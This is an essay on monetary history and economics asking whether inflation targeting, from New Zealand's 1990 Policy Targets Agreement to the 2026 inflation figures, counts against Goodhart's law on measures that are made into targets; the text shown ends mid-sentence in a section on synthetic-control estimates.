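# Inflation targeting as a counterexample to Goodhart's law

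## How inflation targeting began and how it works

Inflation targeting is a monetary policy in which a central bank publicly commits to a numerical inflation rate or range, most often around 2% a year, and is accountable for missing it. New Zealand adopted it first, in 1990, and most rich countries and many poorer ones have followed. Before inflation targeting, central banks mostly tried to control something else, such as the money supply or the exchange rate, and expected inflation to respond.

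Inflation targeting interests people outside economics because of Goodhart's law. In its popular form, the law is that any measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target, because people find ways to move the number without delivering what it stood for. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark in 1975, about statistical regularities. A published inflation target is a very clear case of a measure made into a target, and it has lasted more than 35 years. Whether it counts against the law depends a good deal on what exactly the central bank promised, what it could leave out, and how often the promise changed.

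### Prices, interest rates and expectations

The usual measure of inflation is the yearly change in the consumer price index (CPI), an official index of the cost of a basket of household goods and services. If the basket cost $1,000 a year ago and costs $1,020 now, inflation is 2%. The index is imperfect because new products appear and old ones improve. If a washing machine's price rises because the machine is better, for example, the index may count the improvement as inflation. For reasons like these, economists generally think that the CPI overstates the true rise in prices, and that prices can be stable even when measured inflation is slightly above zero.

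A central bank influences consumer prices indirectly, by setting a short-term interest rate or controlling the cash that commercial banks hold with it. This affects prices in two main ways. When the rate goes up, households and firms borrow and spend less, and sellers facing weaker demand find it harder to charge more. A higher rate also tends to draw in foreign money and push up the currency, which makes imports cheaper. Changes in the exchange rate affect prices fairly quickly, while changes in spending affect them slowly. Kiley and Mishkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Inflation Targeting from the 1990s to 2020s*, put the delay before the results of a policy change show up in inflation at two years or more.

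Because of this delay, inflation this quarter is largely the product of old decisions, so a bank that reacted only to the latest figure would always be late and might swing interest rates violently in trying to catch up. A bank can instead aim at its own forecast of inflation a year or two ahead. Economists who counted the problem against inflation as a target had missed this option, according to Charles Freedman in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, written when he was deputy governor of the Bank of Canada. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson called the approach "inflation forecast targeting", and it is how the regime works in practice. The bank publishes a forecast and explains what interest rates should bring inflation back to the target, and outsiders judge whether the forecast is believable.

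Announcing the number is supposed to do some of the work by itself. Suppose a union expects prices to rise 6% next year. It will ask for at least 6% more pay, and an employer who expects the same will agree and raise prices to cover it. In the simplest textbook form,

inflation = expected inflation + pressure of demand + shocks.

If everyone expects 6% inflation and the central bank wants 2%, it has to reduce demand enough to bring inflation down four points, and people lose their jobs in the process. If everyone believes an announcement of 2%, the bank can reduce demand much less. But a government can promise low inflation, wait until unions and firms have signed contracts on that basis, and then loosen policy to get a boom before an election. People who see this coming do not believe the promise, and the country ends up with high inflation and no boom. Economists call this the time-inconsistency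 problem, and McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, name it as a strong influence on the law that gave New Zealand's central bank its independence.

### Why steering the money supply failed

Inflation seems an awkward target to hold a central bank to, because it responds late to policy and is also affected by oil prices and droughts. In the 1970s central banks preferred an intermediate target, a quantity they could control more directly and observe sooner, and which they thought led to the final goal. The most popular choice was the money supply.

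The reasoning rested on the quantity theory of money, which the economist Paul Gomme set out in *Canada's Money Targeting Experiment*, an article for the Cleveland Fed (1998). The theory starts from an identity:

MV = PY

Here M is the stock of money, P the price level, Y real output, and V velocity, the number of times a dollar buys final output in a year. Money growth plus velocity growth therefore equals inflation plus real output growth. If velocity hardly changes and real output grows 2.5% a year whatever the central bank does, then 10% money growth gives 7.5% inflation, and cutting money growth to 2.5% eliminates inflation. Canada in the early 1970s seemed to fit this well enough. From 1970 to 1975 its narrow money stock, M1 (currency plus demand deposits at the chartered banks), grew 14.5% a year, real output grew 5.5%, and inflation averaged 7.5%, which implies that velocity fell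 only slightly.

In November 1975 Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, announced target ranges for M1 growth that would fall over time. Carter, Mendes and Schembri write that the Bank was "generally successful" in hitting its money growth targets, yet CPI inflation averaged nearly 8% from 1975 until the Bank abandoned the policy in 1982.

Velocity had risen. In the mid-1970s, banks began dropping their requirement that corporate borrowers keep part of a loan in a deposit that paid no interest. They started charging for services that had been free to firms with large balances. They also swept firms' deposits into interest-bearing accounts overnight, which took the money out of M1 because the Bank of Canada measured M1 at the end of the day. Banks introduced savings accounts that paid interest on the daily balance in 1979, and accounts that paid daily interest and also allowed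 cheques in 1981. Canadians could then buy the same amount with much less M1. Gomme cites one estimate that the accumulated shift reached 28% of M1 by 1982; Freedman gives about 15% for the early 1980s. On either figure, policy was a good deal looser than the Bank believed when it was judging policy by M1.

Freedman adds a second, less well-known fault. Demand for M1 was very sensitive to interest rates, so when a burst of spending pushed M1 above its target range, a small rise in rates was enough to bring it back. But that rise did little to slow the spending, so the Bank could meet its target and still let inflation build.

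Did the banks game the target? Gomme considers the possibility. When M1 ran above its range the Bank of Canada raised interest rates, which cut into the banks' lending, so the banks as a group had a reason to move deposits out of M1, and six large ones dominated the industry. He finds it "not difficult to imagine" that they acted together. But imagining is all the evidence there is on this point, and his own account supplies a duller explanation: the cash-management methods came from the United States, and credit unions offered the daily-interest accounts first, so that the banks had to follow or lose customers. On balance the M1 target seems to have failed mainly because banking changed around it, and not because anyone set out to beat it. (Wage and price controls, in force for the first three years, make even the early fall in inflation hard to credit to the target.)

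Bouey's famous summary was, "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us." The Bank spent much of the 1980s looking for a better aggregate and found none stable enough. Gomme concluded that one way around Goodhart's law is to drop intermediate targets and aim at the final one. Canada did this in 1991, after another country had already tried it.

### From a television interview to a statute

New Zealand had one of the worst inflation records among rich countries. Inflation ran at around 10% to 15% for most of the 1970s and 1980s. Consumer prices rose 480% in total between 1974 and 1988, according to a figure reprinted in *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Governments tightened policy several times but backed off when job losses began. Inflation fell sharply only once, in the early 1980s, because of a freeze on wages and prices, and it rose again after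 the freeze ended.

A Labour government took office in New Zealand in July 1984, floated the currency and let interest rates rise. Two years later its finance minister, Roger Douglas, asked officials how to make monetary policy harder to manipulate for short-term political ends. The government was then rebuilding the whole public sector so that managers would be free to manage and would answer for measurable outputs. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was hard to fit into this scheme. *Inflation targeting*, a 1999 address by Murray Sherwin on behalf of the Bank, recalls that officials considered holding it to some measure of base money, roughly the cash that the central bank itself issues, but could find no stable relation between that output and prices. They settled for holding the Bank responsible for the outcome, inflation, through an employment contract for the governor that would state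 the inflation goal.

By early 1988 inflation had fallen a long way, but Douglas worried that employers, unions and markets expected it to settle at 5% to 7%. On 1 April 1988, without consulting officials or, apparently, his colleagues, he said in a television interview that policy would now aim to bring inflation down to "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" over the next couple of years. The announcement surprised everyone, including the Reserve Bank. Officials then added one percentage point to the top of the minister's range to allow for the upward bias in the CPI, which gave a target range of 0 to 2%. Michael Reddell, who headed the Bank's monetary policy unit, said that the range came about "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off", according to Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025).

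Douglas told The Japan Times in 2023, "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck." But according to records from 1988, he announced 0 to 1%, and 2% was the officials' ceiling. A minister picked a low number to change what people expected, and officials adjusted it for a known flaw in the index. Nobody derived the target from a model of what inflation rate would serve New Zealanders best.

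Parliament passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act in December 1989, and it took effect on 1 February 1990. The Act replaced a list of objectives (production, trade, full employment and stable prices) with one, "stability in the general level of prices". Of the 23 submissions to the select committee, 10 raised concerns about the single objective. The Act let the Bank choose its instruments but not its goal. The finance minister and the governor had to agree on specific targets and publish them, and the minister could have the governor removed for inadequate performance. The Act did not require the targets to be for inflation. Don Brash, the first governor under the new law, later said in a Reserve Bank speech that the drafting would have allowed a target for the exchange rate, nominal income or conceivably money, but that everyone understood it would be the inflation number already in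 circulation.

### The first Policy Targets Agreement

Brash and the finance minister signed the first Policy Targets Agreement (PTA), about a page long, on 2 March 1990 (New Zealand Gazette, *Education and Finance Notices*, 1990). The Bank had to achieve price stability, which the signatories took to mean annual inflation of 0 to 2%, by the year ending December 1992. It then had to keep inflation in that range until the governor's term ended on 31 August 1993, and leave conditions that would keep prices stable afterwards. Each of its policy statements had to include a projected path for inflation over the next five years.

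Most of the rest concerns what would happen if the number misbehaved. Four kinds of event would open the targets to renegotiation:

- a gap of at least half a percentage point, in 1992 or 1993, between CPI inflation and a second price index that the Bank was to construct;
- any change in the goods and services tax (GST), or a change in other indirect taxes big enough to move the price level by half a percentage point within a year, if it would directly affect inflation in 1992 or 1993;
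- a significant change in export or import prices;
- a crisis such as a natural disaster or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock.

The signatories distinguished between the first-round and second-round effects of tax and trade shocks. If a higher GST raised prices by 2%, the Bank could accept that increase, but it had to resist any further rise caused by workers winning 2% more pay to compensate and firms passing on the cost. The agreement also explicitly excluded higher wages and profit margins as grounds for changing the target.

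The second price index shows that the signatories worried about their measure before anyone had been judged by it. New Zealand's CPI was unusual in counting both the purchase price of homes and the cost of mortgages. As a result, when the Bank raised interest rates to bring inflation down, mortgage payments rose, which at first pushed measured inflation up. The minister and the governor kept the CPI as the target "for practical purposes", since people knew it, but told the Bank to build an alternative that replaced those housing costs with imputed rents, meaning what owners would pay to rent their own homes. The Bank had to publish this index every quarter and make sure reputable outsiders could verify the calculation. Presumably they asked for verification because the Bank would be compiling an index that could give it an easier target.

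Much of this arrangement was short-lived. Renegotiating the target after every shock proved impractical and risked making it look negotiable. A new agreement in December 1990 instead listed shocks that could excuse a miss. The Bank would exclude the effects of these shocks from its own measure of underlying inflation. The government elected in October 1990 also postponed the deadline by a year. A later PTA replaced the test based on the housing-adjusted index with a simpler comparison of the CPI with and without interest costs.

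The Bank did not need the extra year. Inflation was inside the range by 1991 and stayed there until June 1995, when bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables and pushed inflation to 2.2%. Most of the fall had already happened, since inflation was below 5% before the new framework began, according to *Legislating for independence* in Te Ara, the official encyclopedia. Lowering inflation also raised unemployment, which went from 6.4% when Brash became governor in 1988 to 11% three years later, though the 1987 stock market crash and the government's other reforms probably contributed.

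### How the target has changed

New Zealand's ministers and governors signed 13 Policy Targets Agreements between 1990 and 2017, and changed the target range twice. In 1996 a new coalition of the National and New Zealand First parties widened it to 0 to 3%. The Bank had not asked for this, but it had come to think that holding inflation inside a two-point band would require damaging swings in interest rates and output, and was comfortable with the change.

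In 2002 the range became 1 to 3%, and the agreement now referred to future inflation "on average over the medium term". Reddell, by then one of the governor's three direct reports, describes the episode in *Raising the inflation target….in 2002*, on his blog Croaking Cassandra. His short explanation for the higher range is "politics". Underlying inflation had never been in the bottom third of the old range, the Bank was projecting large rate rises to bring it back to the middle, and ministers wondered why they should not simply lift the floor. The prime minister, Helen Clark, was keen to copy Australia's target, centred on 2.5%. Alan Bollard, the incoming governor, refused, and staff advised that 2.5% would not really be consistent with the statute. Reddell allows that others will remember it differently. If he is right, the minister and the governor moved the target partly to where inflation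 already was, which matters when judging how well inflation kept to it. The middle of the range rose from 1% in 1990 to 1.5% in 1996 and 2% in 2002.

The 2002 change is a small test of whether people listen to these announcements, but the two insider accounts differ on how the public reacted. McDermott and Williams cite later Bank research that found long-run inflation expectations rose immediately, while Reddell says the survey measures showed no immediate rise. In 2012 the minister and the governor added an explicit focus on the 2% midpoint because expectations had been near the top of the range for most of the period. The Bank had already been aiming at 2% in practice, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*.

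The last PTA, of March 2018, gave the Bank a second objective, to support "maximum sustainable employment", but set no numerical target for it. McDermott and Williams, both then at the Bank, welcomed the omission because no single indicator captures maximum sustainable employment. Unemployment can fall because firms are hiring or because discouraged people have stopped looking for work. In April 2019 a new Monetary Policy Committee took over decisions from the governor, and a remit, which the finance minister normally issues to the committee, replaced the PTA. In 2021 the government also told the committee to assess how its decisions affected house prices, a duty that was moved out of the remit's objectives in June 2023. In December 2023 a new government removed the employment objective and left the inflation target unchanged, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy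 Remit amended* (2023). Under the remit, the committee should still avoid unnecessary volatility in employment and other variables.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Framework* page still lists that remit, in effect since 20 December 2023, as current in late 2026. It sets a target of 1 to 3% for future annual inflation over the medium term, with a focus on the 2% midpoint. On 19 November 2026 the governor, Anna Breman, said that inflation was above the midpoint, largely because of geopolitical tensions and fuel costs, and that the goal was to return it sustainably to 2% (Xinhua, *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery*, 2026).

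The employment objective could still come back. Before the November 2026 election, the Labour Party promised to restore it (interest.co.nz, *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*), and the leader of New Zealand First also favoured the idea. The preliminary count gave National, ACT and New Zealand First a combined 67 of 131 seats, and analysts at Brown Brothers Harriman thought a change had become less likely (EconoTimes, *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says*, 2026). The debate is over what other objective, if any, should accompany the inflation target.

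### The spread to other countries

Canada became the second country to adopt an inflation target in February 1991, when its government and central bank announced a path for inflation down to 3% by the end of 1992 and 2% by the end of 1995, with one percentage point of leeway on either side. When the governor, John Crow, met other central bankers in Basel the next month, they thought he had very little chance of hitting the targets and that the Bank would lose its credibility if he failed. Freedman notes that in 1975 a large literature had supported the money targets that went on to fail, whereas in 1991 the typical published conclusion was that inflation would not make an especially good target. A recession helped bring Canadian inflation down to 1.5% by 1992.

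Britain announced a target in October 1992 and Sweden in January 1993, both soon after currency crises had forced them to abandon their exchange-rate pegs. Finland and Australia followed in 1993. According to Freedman, the early adopters all had a history of fairly high inflation, a floating currency (sometimes not by choice) and no monetary aggregate stable enough to guide policy. They adopted inflation targets largely because the alternatives had failed. Countries with better inflation records adopted targets later. The United States Federal Reserve announced a formal 2% target only in 2012, and Japan followed in 2013.

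Poorer countries adopted inflation targeting more gradually. Staff at the International Monetary Fund argued in 1998 that a country first needed an independent central bank, good forecasting and developed financial markets. By 2006, after Chile, Mexico and others had managed to target inflation, two of the Fund's economists concluded that strict preconditions were unnecessary. India adopted a target in 2016.

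The number of countries that target inflation depends on the source and its definition of a target. Among a selection of advanced and large emerging economies, Kiley and Mishkin count 8 inflation targeters at the end of 1993, 21 at the end of 2007 and 24 at the end of 2023, out of 35 economies listed for that year. Their table doesn't cover every country, and it treats the euro area as a single entry, so considerably more than 24 countries have an inflation target. The 11 economies without one in 2023 include China, Argentina and Egypt, whose policy they classify as discretion, and Denmark and Hong Kong, which manage their exchange rates instead.

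## The argument that inflation targeting refutes a universal law of gaming

People use "Goodhart's law" for at least three different claims, and the long survival of inflation targets counts against only some of them.

### Three claims with one name

In 1975, Goodhart, then a monetary economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He later explained the background in an encyclopedia entry, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country that adopted a money target had picked the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed some of them anyway, but the breakdowns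 seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Selection could explain some of what he noticed. If a government compares several measures of money and picks the one with the best record, part of that record is probably luck, so the relationship will tend to look worse afterwards even if the target changes nobody's behaviour.

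Goodhart's 1975 remark is about a relationship between two quantities. Canada's M1 was still a correct count of currency and demand deposits in 1982, but it no longer predicted spending well.

People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities. She was rewording Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure"; Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* reproduces both passages. Strathern's example is the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree that most British students hope for. The more people expect students to get one, the worse the grade becomes at telling students apart. This can happen without any cheating, for example if teaching improves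 so much that nearly everyone earns a 2.1.

According to the universal gaming claim, every indicator fails once it becomes a target, because people cheat. Mario Biagioli, a professor of law and of science and technology studies, writes in *Watch out for cheats in citation game* (2016) that a feature of the economy picked as an indicator "inexorably ceases to function as that indicator because people start to game it". His subject was scientific publishing, which gave him good reason for pessimism. Journals had already retracted at least 300 papers over rigged peer review, and some authors had supplied fake e-mail addresses for reviewers so that they could review their own work. In Radix UK's *Big data*, David Boyle, who interviewed Goodhart for a book on targets, likewise sees "no escape" from the effects of Goodhart's law.

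The money targets that prompted Goodhart's law are weak evidence for gaming, because ordinary changes in banking seem to explain most of what went wrong with them in Canada.

Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart was not calling targets a bad idea in general, and hardly could have been, given his job. That seems right about what Goodhart meant in 1975, but his encyclopedia entry is closer to the popular version of his law. He writes there that people usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet a target. The authorities who set it often want to show success, so they may also change their own behaviour, or hold back when they see others manipulating the result. These are temptations, which people sometimes resist or lack the means to act on.

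One good counterexample is enough to refute the universal gaming claim, because "inexorably" allows no exceptions. It would also refute Strathern's sentence taken literally, though most people who repeat it probably mean it as a proverb.

A claim about what usually happens is much harder to refute than a universal law. The New Zealand economist Brian Easton, in *Notes on Targeting* (2023), holds only that intermediate targets are "likely to be corrupted". One of his examples is a hospital with a target for emergency department waiting times, where staff keep patients outside in ambulances so that the clock does not start. To refute Easton, someone would have to examine many targets and find that most of them stayed sound. Inflation might not belong among them, since it is arguably a final target rather than an intermediate one. Easton also gives an example of scoring that worked. When rugby's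 authorities raised the value of a try, teams played a more open game and scored more tries. Targets are supposed to change behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show corruption.

The words "tend to" protect Goodhart's 1975 remark in the same way. The economist Noah Smith calls it "obviously false" in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), because populations that wash their hands more still have less disease, even though governments have used this correlation to control infection. He adds that people still drive less when a tax raises the price of petrol. These cases refute a stronger version by Jon Danielsson, which Wikipedia also quotes, that any statistical relationship "will break down when used for policy purposes". But they are only two exceptions to a claim about a tendency. In both, one thing plainly causes the other, and such relationships presumably survive control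 better than most. Smith accepts a narrower version, in which financial assets become unreliable as economic indicators once a government tries to regulate them. He points out that this can happen because the policy works, without anyone anticipating or evading it.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against the universal gaming claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments and the public judged central bankers by a published inflation number.
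2. For decades, that number went on tracking what its designers wanted it to track.
3. The number is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal from which it can come apart.
4. So people do not corrupt every proxy that someone announces as a target.

The logic is fine, and the difficulties are all in the premises.

Governments tried to hold central bankers to their inflation targets. New Zealand's governor could lose the job for missing the target. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England had to write to the finance minister whenever inflation was a percentage point off target, explaining why, what the Bank would do and how long it would take, according to Hans Genberg's *Inflation Targeting - the Holy Grail of Monetary Policy* (2002). Mervyn King, who was governor from 2003 to 2013, writes in *Inflation Targets* (2024) that the standard for judging policymakers afterwards was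 average inflation during their time in office. But King also quotes a description of the New Zealand framework that says the governor would be assessed mainly on the central bank's judgements and its response to new developments. If a good explanation can excuse a missed target, central bankers may have been under much less pressure to fake the inflation figure than a hospital manager with a waiting-time target is to fake waiting times.

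On the second premise, King says that central banks kept inflation close to target for almost thirty years, until the high inflation of 2020–23. This shows that they hit the target, but the premise also requires the official number to match what people really paid, because a bank can hit its target when someone has fiddled the figures. The strongest objection is that governments had the means to fiddle, since they set some prices themselves and can move the target, as New Zealand's government did in 1996 and 2002.

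How hard the target was to hit also matters. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, a column on the economist Surjit Bhalla's website, argues that globalisation and regression to the mean should be seriously considered as causes of low inflation between 1989 and 2021. If they caused much of the low inflation, central banks had an easy target for most of the period and little reason to cheat, so the inflation figure would have stayed reliable without being tested much.

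New Zealand's first Policy Targets Agreement supports the third premise. Its signatories wrote that inflation of 0 to 2% would "be taken to represent" price stability, which suggests they treated that range as a stand-in. Price stability is harder to measure. *Let's Forget about 2% Inflation*, a guest post on the blog Econbrowser, quotes former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan's definition, under which prices are stable when expected changes in them do not effectively alter the decisions of businesses and households. No consumer price index measures that directly. The objection to this premise is that low inflation is the goal, or is so close to it that the gap hardly matters. If so, inflation targeting was never the kind of case the law is about.

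Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion is modest. Someone could accept it and still believe that people corrupt nine out of ten announced targets.

### The comparison with money targets

The Bank of Canada did badly with its M1 target and, within a generation, much better with its inflation target. The institution was much the same in both periods, so something about the choice of target seems to matter. This weakens one possible defense of the universal gaming claim, which is that central banks are unusual because their staff are too honest, or outsiders watch them too closely, for any of their targets to fail.

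The likely reason is that a money target is useful only while money and inflation keep a stable relationship, which they did not do in Canada, whereas an inflation target does not require any particular relationship to stay fixed. If interest rates start to affect prices more weakly or more slowly, the Bank can move rates further or sooner and keep the same target, provided it notices the change in time.

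But many other things changed between the two periods. Central banks got new procedures along with their new targets, and many also gained legal independence. King credits the success of inflation targeting to these procedures and institutions, and stresses that it involved far more than announcing a number from the outset. The money targets also came at a bad time, since financial deregulation in the early 1980s disrupted the link between broad money and total spending. By the 1990s central bankers had learned from those failures, and the early adopters of inflation targets had already brought inflation down considerably or were about to do so in a recession. We can't separate these influences from the effect of the target by comparing the two periods.

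Germany and Switzerland complicate the comparison further. Their central banks set targets for money growth for many years, and Genberg counts them as perhaps the most consistently anti-inflationary of the period after fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s. He argues that they were aiming at low inflation all along, treated money growth as a means to it, and switched from one measure of money to another as the relationships with inflation changed. He makes a similar point about Austria and the Netherlands, which kept inflation low by holding their exchange rates steady against a low-inflation country. So Canada's failure may have come less from targeting money than from keeping to a number after it had stopped being useful.

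### What economists have concluded about inflation targets

Several economists have asked whether Goodhart's law applies to inflation targets. The most favourable answer is in *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a post from CLU CERF, the economic forecasting centre at California Lutheran University. Its author says a proxy can fail because its relationship to the objective changes or because people game it. In the familiar story of gaming, Soviet nail factories made a few giant nails when planners rewarded weight and millions of tiny ones when planners rewarded numbers. The author argues that a central bank avoids both problems by aiming at its objective directly, and so calls an explicit inflation target an "antidote to Goodhart's Law" for the European Central Bank (ECB), whose mandate is low and stable inflation. The author would prefer a target for nominal GDP, the total value of output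 at current prices, at least for the Federal Reserve, which also has to consider employment.

This defence of inflation targeting conflicts with the argument that it is a counterexample to Goodhart's law. If inflation targets work because inflation is the objective, they are not proxies, so their success cannot refute a claim about proxies. The post accepts that the law applies to proxies and recommends avoiding proxies.

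Genberg reached a more conditional answer in 2002. He agreed that inflation, unlike money, is a final objective. But a central bank still has to estimate how its interest rate will affect prices, and those estimates are the kind of statistical regularity Goodhart had in mind. For example, the link between short-term and long-term interest rates could shift, or online trade could make it cheaper for firms to change their prices. Targeting an inflation forecast does not avoid the problem, because the forecast depends on the same estimates. Genberg expected the law to "surely strike again" in this form, and thought it would undermine inflation targeting too if central banks kept to a fixed rule for setting rates. On his view, the 1975 remark can be true of the relationships a central bank relies on to meet its inflation target, even if the target itself survives.

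In *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006), Goodhart considered whether his law sheds light on the euro area's inflation experience and on criticism of the ECB's strategy. The ECB had a numerical definition of price stability and also gave money growth a formal place in its analysis, known as the monetary pillar. In separate remarks from about the same time, *Otmar Issing and the Monetary Pillar*, Goodhart recalls an "embarrassingly large number" of studies suggesting that demand for money would be even more stable in the euro than in the currencies it replaced. Instead, broad money growth surged in 2000–01 just as output growth fell sharply. As far as he could tell, the surge had little or no influence on the ECB's interest rate decisions. The relationship was therefore unreliable even though the ECB was not relying on it heavily, which suggests that money targets might have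 failed in the 1970s and 1980s even if targeting had not disturbed the relationship.

Carmen and Vincent Reinhart read the evidence the other way. In *The Fed should be careful what it wishes for* (2018), they wrote that central banks in rich countries were providing new case studies "confirming Goodhart's Law". In the six years since the Federal Reserve announced its 2% target, inflation had been below it in every quarter but one. They argued that the Fed paid too little attention to the rest of the world. US exports and imports together had grown to nearly 30% of GDP, more than three times the average for the 40 years before fixed exchange rates broke down. Competition from countries with many low-wage workers was also holding down costs. A busy American economy therefore pushed up American prices less than it used to. Yet the minutes of the Fed's January 2018 meeting contained more than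 a thousand words on what determines inflation and did not mention trading partners, commodity prices or the value of the dollar.

That may well explain why the Fed missed its target, but it does not fit Goodhart's law well. The relationship between spending and prices weakened because of trade, which would have grown with or without a 2% target. The explanation also involves no gaming, and officials willing to manipulate the figures are unlikely to have accepted six years of embarrassing misses.

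Missing a target and corrupting a measure are different failures. Someone who wants to weigh 80 kilos and stays at 90 has missed the target, but the scales still work. Frankel (2019), writing in the Cato Journal, says that central bankers chronically miss the numerical targets they commit to, usually because of unforeseen shocks and only rarely because they were insincere. After some shocks, hitting the target would be the wrong thing to do. Advisor Perspectives (2026) says that inflation targeting now faces a "stern test". If central banks fail to bring inflation back to target, governments may give up on the regime, which would be a serious failure of monetary policy but not evidence that the measure had been corrupted. Corruption would look more like Canada's M1 in the late 1970s, which stayed on target while the cost of living kept climbing.

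## Whether inflation stayed on target, and whether the target was the cause

Inflation can stay near a target for reasons unrelated to the target. After the early 1990s, inflation fell in most of the world, including in countries whose central banks never announced a target. Economists largely agree that inflation was low under targeting, at least until 2021, but disagree about how much targeting contributed.

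### Inflation before and after adoption

*Just Do IT?* (Duncan, Martínez García and Toledo, 2025) compared inflation in 39 economies before and after they adopted inflation targeting, using quarterly data to the end of 2024. In the 12 advanced economies, inflation averaged 5.0% before adoption and 2.5% afterwards. In the 27 emerging and developing economies, it averaged 11.8% before and 4.9% afterwards. The later averages include the worldwide surge of 2021–23. Median inflation after adoption was lower, at 2.0% in the advanced economies and 4.2% in the others.

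An average close to the target can hide long misses. For example, eight years at 1% and two at 6% average 2%. Something a bit like this happened in rich countries. Carl Tannenbaum, chief economist of Northern Trust, writes in Advisor Perspectives that inflation was low for most of the 2010s even though central banks held interest rates very low and greatly expanded their balance sheets. Policymakers then revised their frameworks so that periods above target would make up for periods below it, which he thinks may have made them slow to react when inflation rose sharply. On the inflation data alone, he would rate the past fifteen years of monetary policy as substandard.

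The biggest miss began in 2021. *Pandemic and War Inflation* (Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, 2025), a background paper for the Federal Reserve's policy committee, found that inflation across 26 mostly rich economies peaked at nearly 8% in mid-2022. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains just as consumers switched from services to goods, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed up energy and food prices. Professional forecasters kept predicting that inflation would fall sooner than it did. Central banks' own forecasts were about as bad, which is a serious problem for inflation targeting because the banks set policy based on those forecasts.

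Lipińska and colleagues conclude that keeping inflation near target during the surge would have significantly damaged jobs and output, because most of the rise came from shortages and shifts in relative prices. But they also cite economists who think strong demand was the main cause, in which case higher interest rates could have prevented more of the surge. Sinyakov, Chernyadyev and Morozov, who defend inflation targeting, concede that central banks in advanced economies started raising rates only when inflation was already extremely high. They think a decade of overly low inflation had made these banks more tolerant of high inflation.

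Inflation fell steadily through 2023 and was approaching its pre-pandemic level by early 2025. In Canada, it had been near 2% for more than a year by December 2025, according to investingLive's (2025) summary of a speech by Tiff Macklem, the central bank's governor.

A conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices since early 2026, and inflation is above target again in Canada, Britain and New Zealand. The figures in the table are from Mukherjee's *Canada's annual inflation rate held steady at 3.1% in October* (2026) and Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) and *New Zealand annual inflation down to 3.7 pct in Q3* (2026).

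| Country | Target | Latest inflation | Inflation without some energy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2%, in a range of 1 to 3% | 3.1% (October) | 2.0%, leaving out energy |
| Britain | 2% | 3.6% (October) | 2.8%, leaving out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco |
| New Zealand | 1 to 3%, with a focus on 2% | 3.7% (September quarter) | 3.2%, if petrol prices had not changed |

The last column uses a different measure for each country, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Energy seems to account for all of Canada's miss but only part of New Zealand's, where inflation would have been above the range even if petrol prices had not changed. Electricity there cost 9.3% more than a year earlier, and local authority charges were up 6.2%. Britain's position is likely to get worse before it improves. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecasts inflation of around 5% by the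 middle of 2027. In November the Bank's policy committee voted 8–1 to raise the interest rate to 4%, and the dissenter wanted a larger increase.

### Regression to the mean

*An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* reports that all nine of the earliest adopters had lower average inflation in the three years after they adopted a target. The targets may not have caused the fall, because the countries that adopted them mostly had high inflation to begin with. When inflation is unusually high, partly through bad luck, it tends to come down whatever anyone does, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

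Suppose there are 100 countries, and in each decade a country has inflation of either 5% or 1%, depending purely on luck. In the first decade, 50 countries have 5% inflation and 50 have 1%. Forty of the countries with 5% inflation adopt an inflation target because they are worried about inflation, but only 10 of the countries with 1% do. The targets have no effect. In the second decade everyone's luck is drawn again, so the countries that had 5% inflation and those that had 1% now both average 3%.

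- The 50 adopters see inflation fall by 1.2 points on average, because 40 of them fell by 2 points and 10 rose by 2 points.
- The 50 non-adopters see it rise by 1.2 points.
- Targeting therefore seems to have lowered inflation by 2.4 points.

If we compare only the countries that started with 5% inflation, the effect disappears, because inflation fell by 2 points whether or not they adopted a target.

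Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan made this correction with real data in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004). In simplified form, they estimated

change in inflation = a + b × (1 if the country adopted a target, otherwise 0) + c × starting inflation.

Without the last term, b is negative and targeting looks effective. With it, the estimated effect for seven rich adopters was a fall of about half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. They compared targeting to a coach's advice that a baseball player in a batting slump sleep with the bat beside his pillow. The slump would usually end anyway, but the player credits the advice. In 2023, Surjit Bhalla, Karan Bhasin and Prakash Loungani repeated the exercise with further decades of data. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* reports that the result still holds, and equally well for emerging and developing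 economies.

This objection is most convincing for countries where high inflation was temporary. It fits New Zealand badly, because inflation there stayed high for nearly two decades. But New Zealand's inflation had already fallen a long way by early 1988, before the government announced any target, so the target can't explain all of the fall.

### Comparisons with synthetic countries

Another way to estimate the effect is to construct a stand-in for each adopter. The synthetic control method compares a country with a weighted mix of countries that did not adopt a target, chosen so that inflation in the mix moved like the country's own inflation before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap that opens up afterwards:

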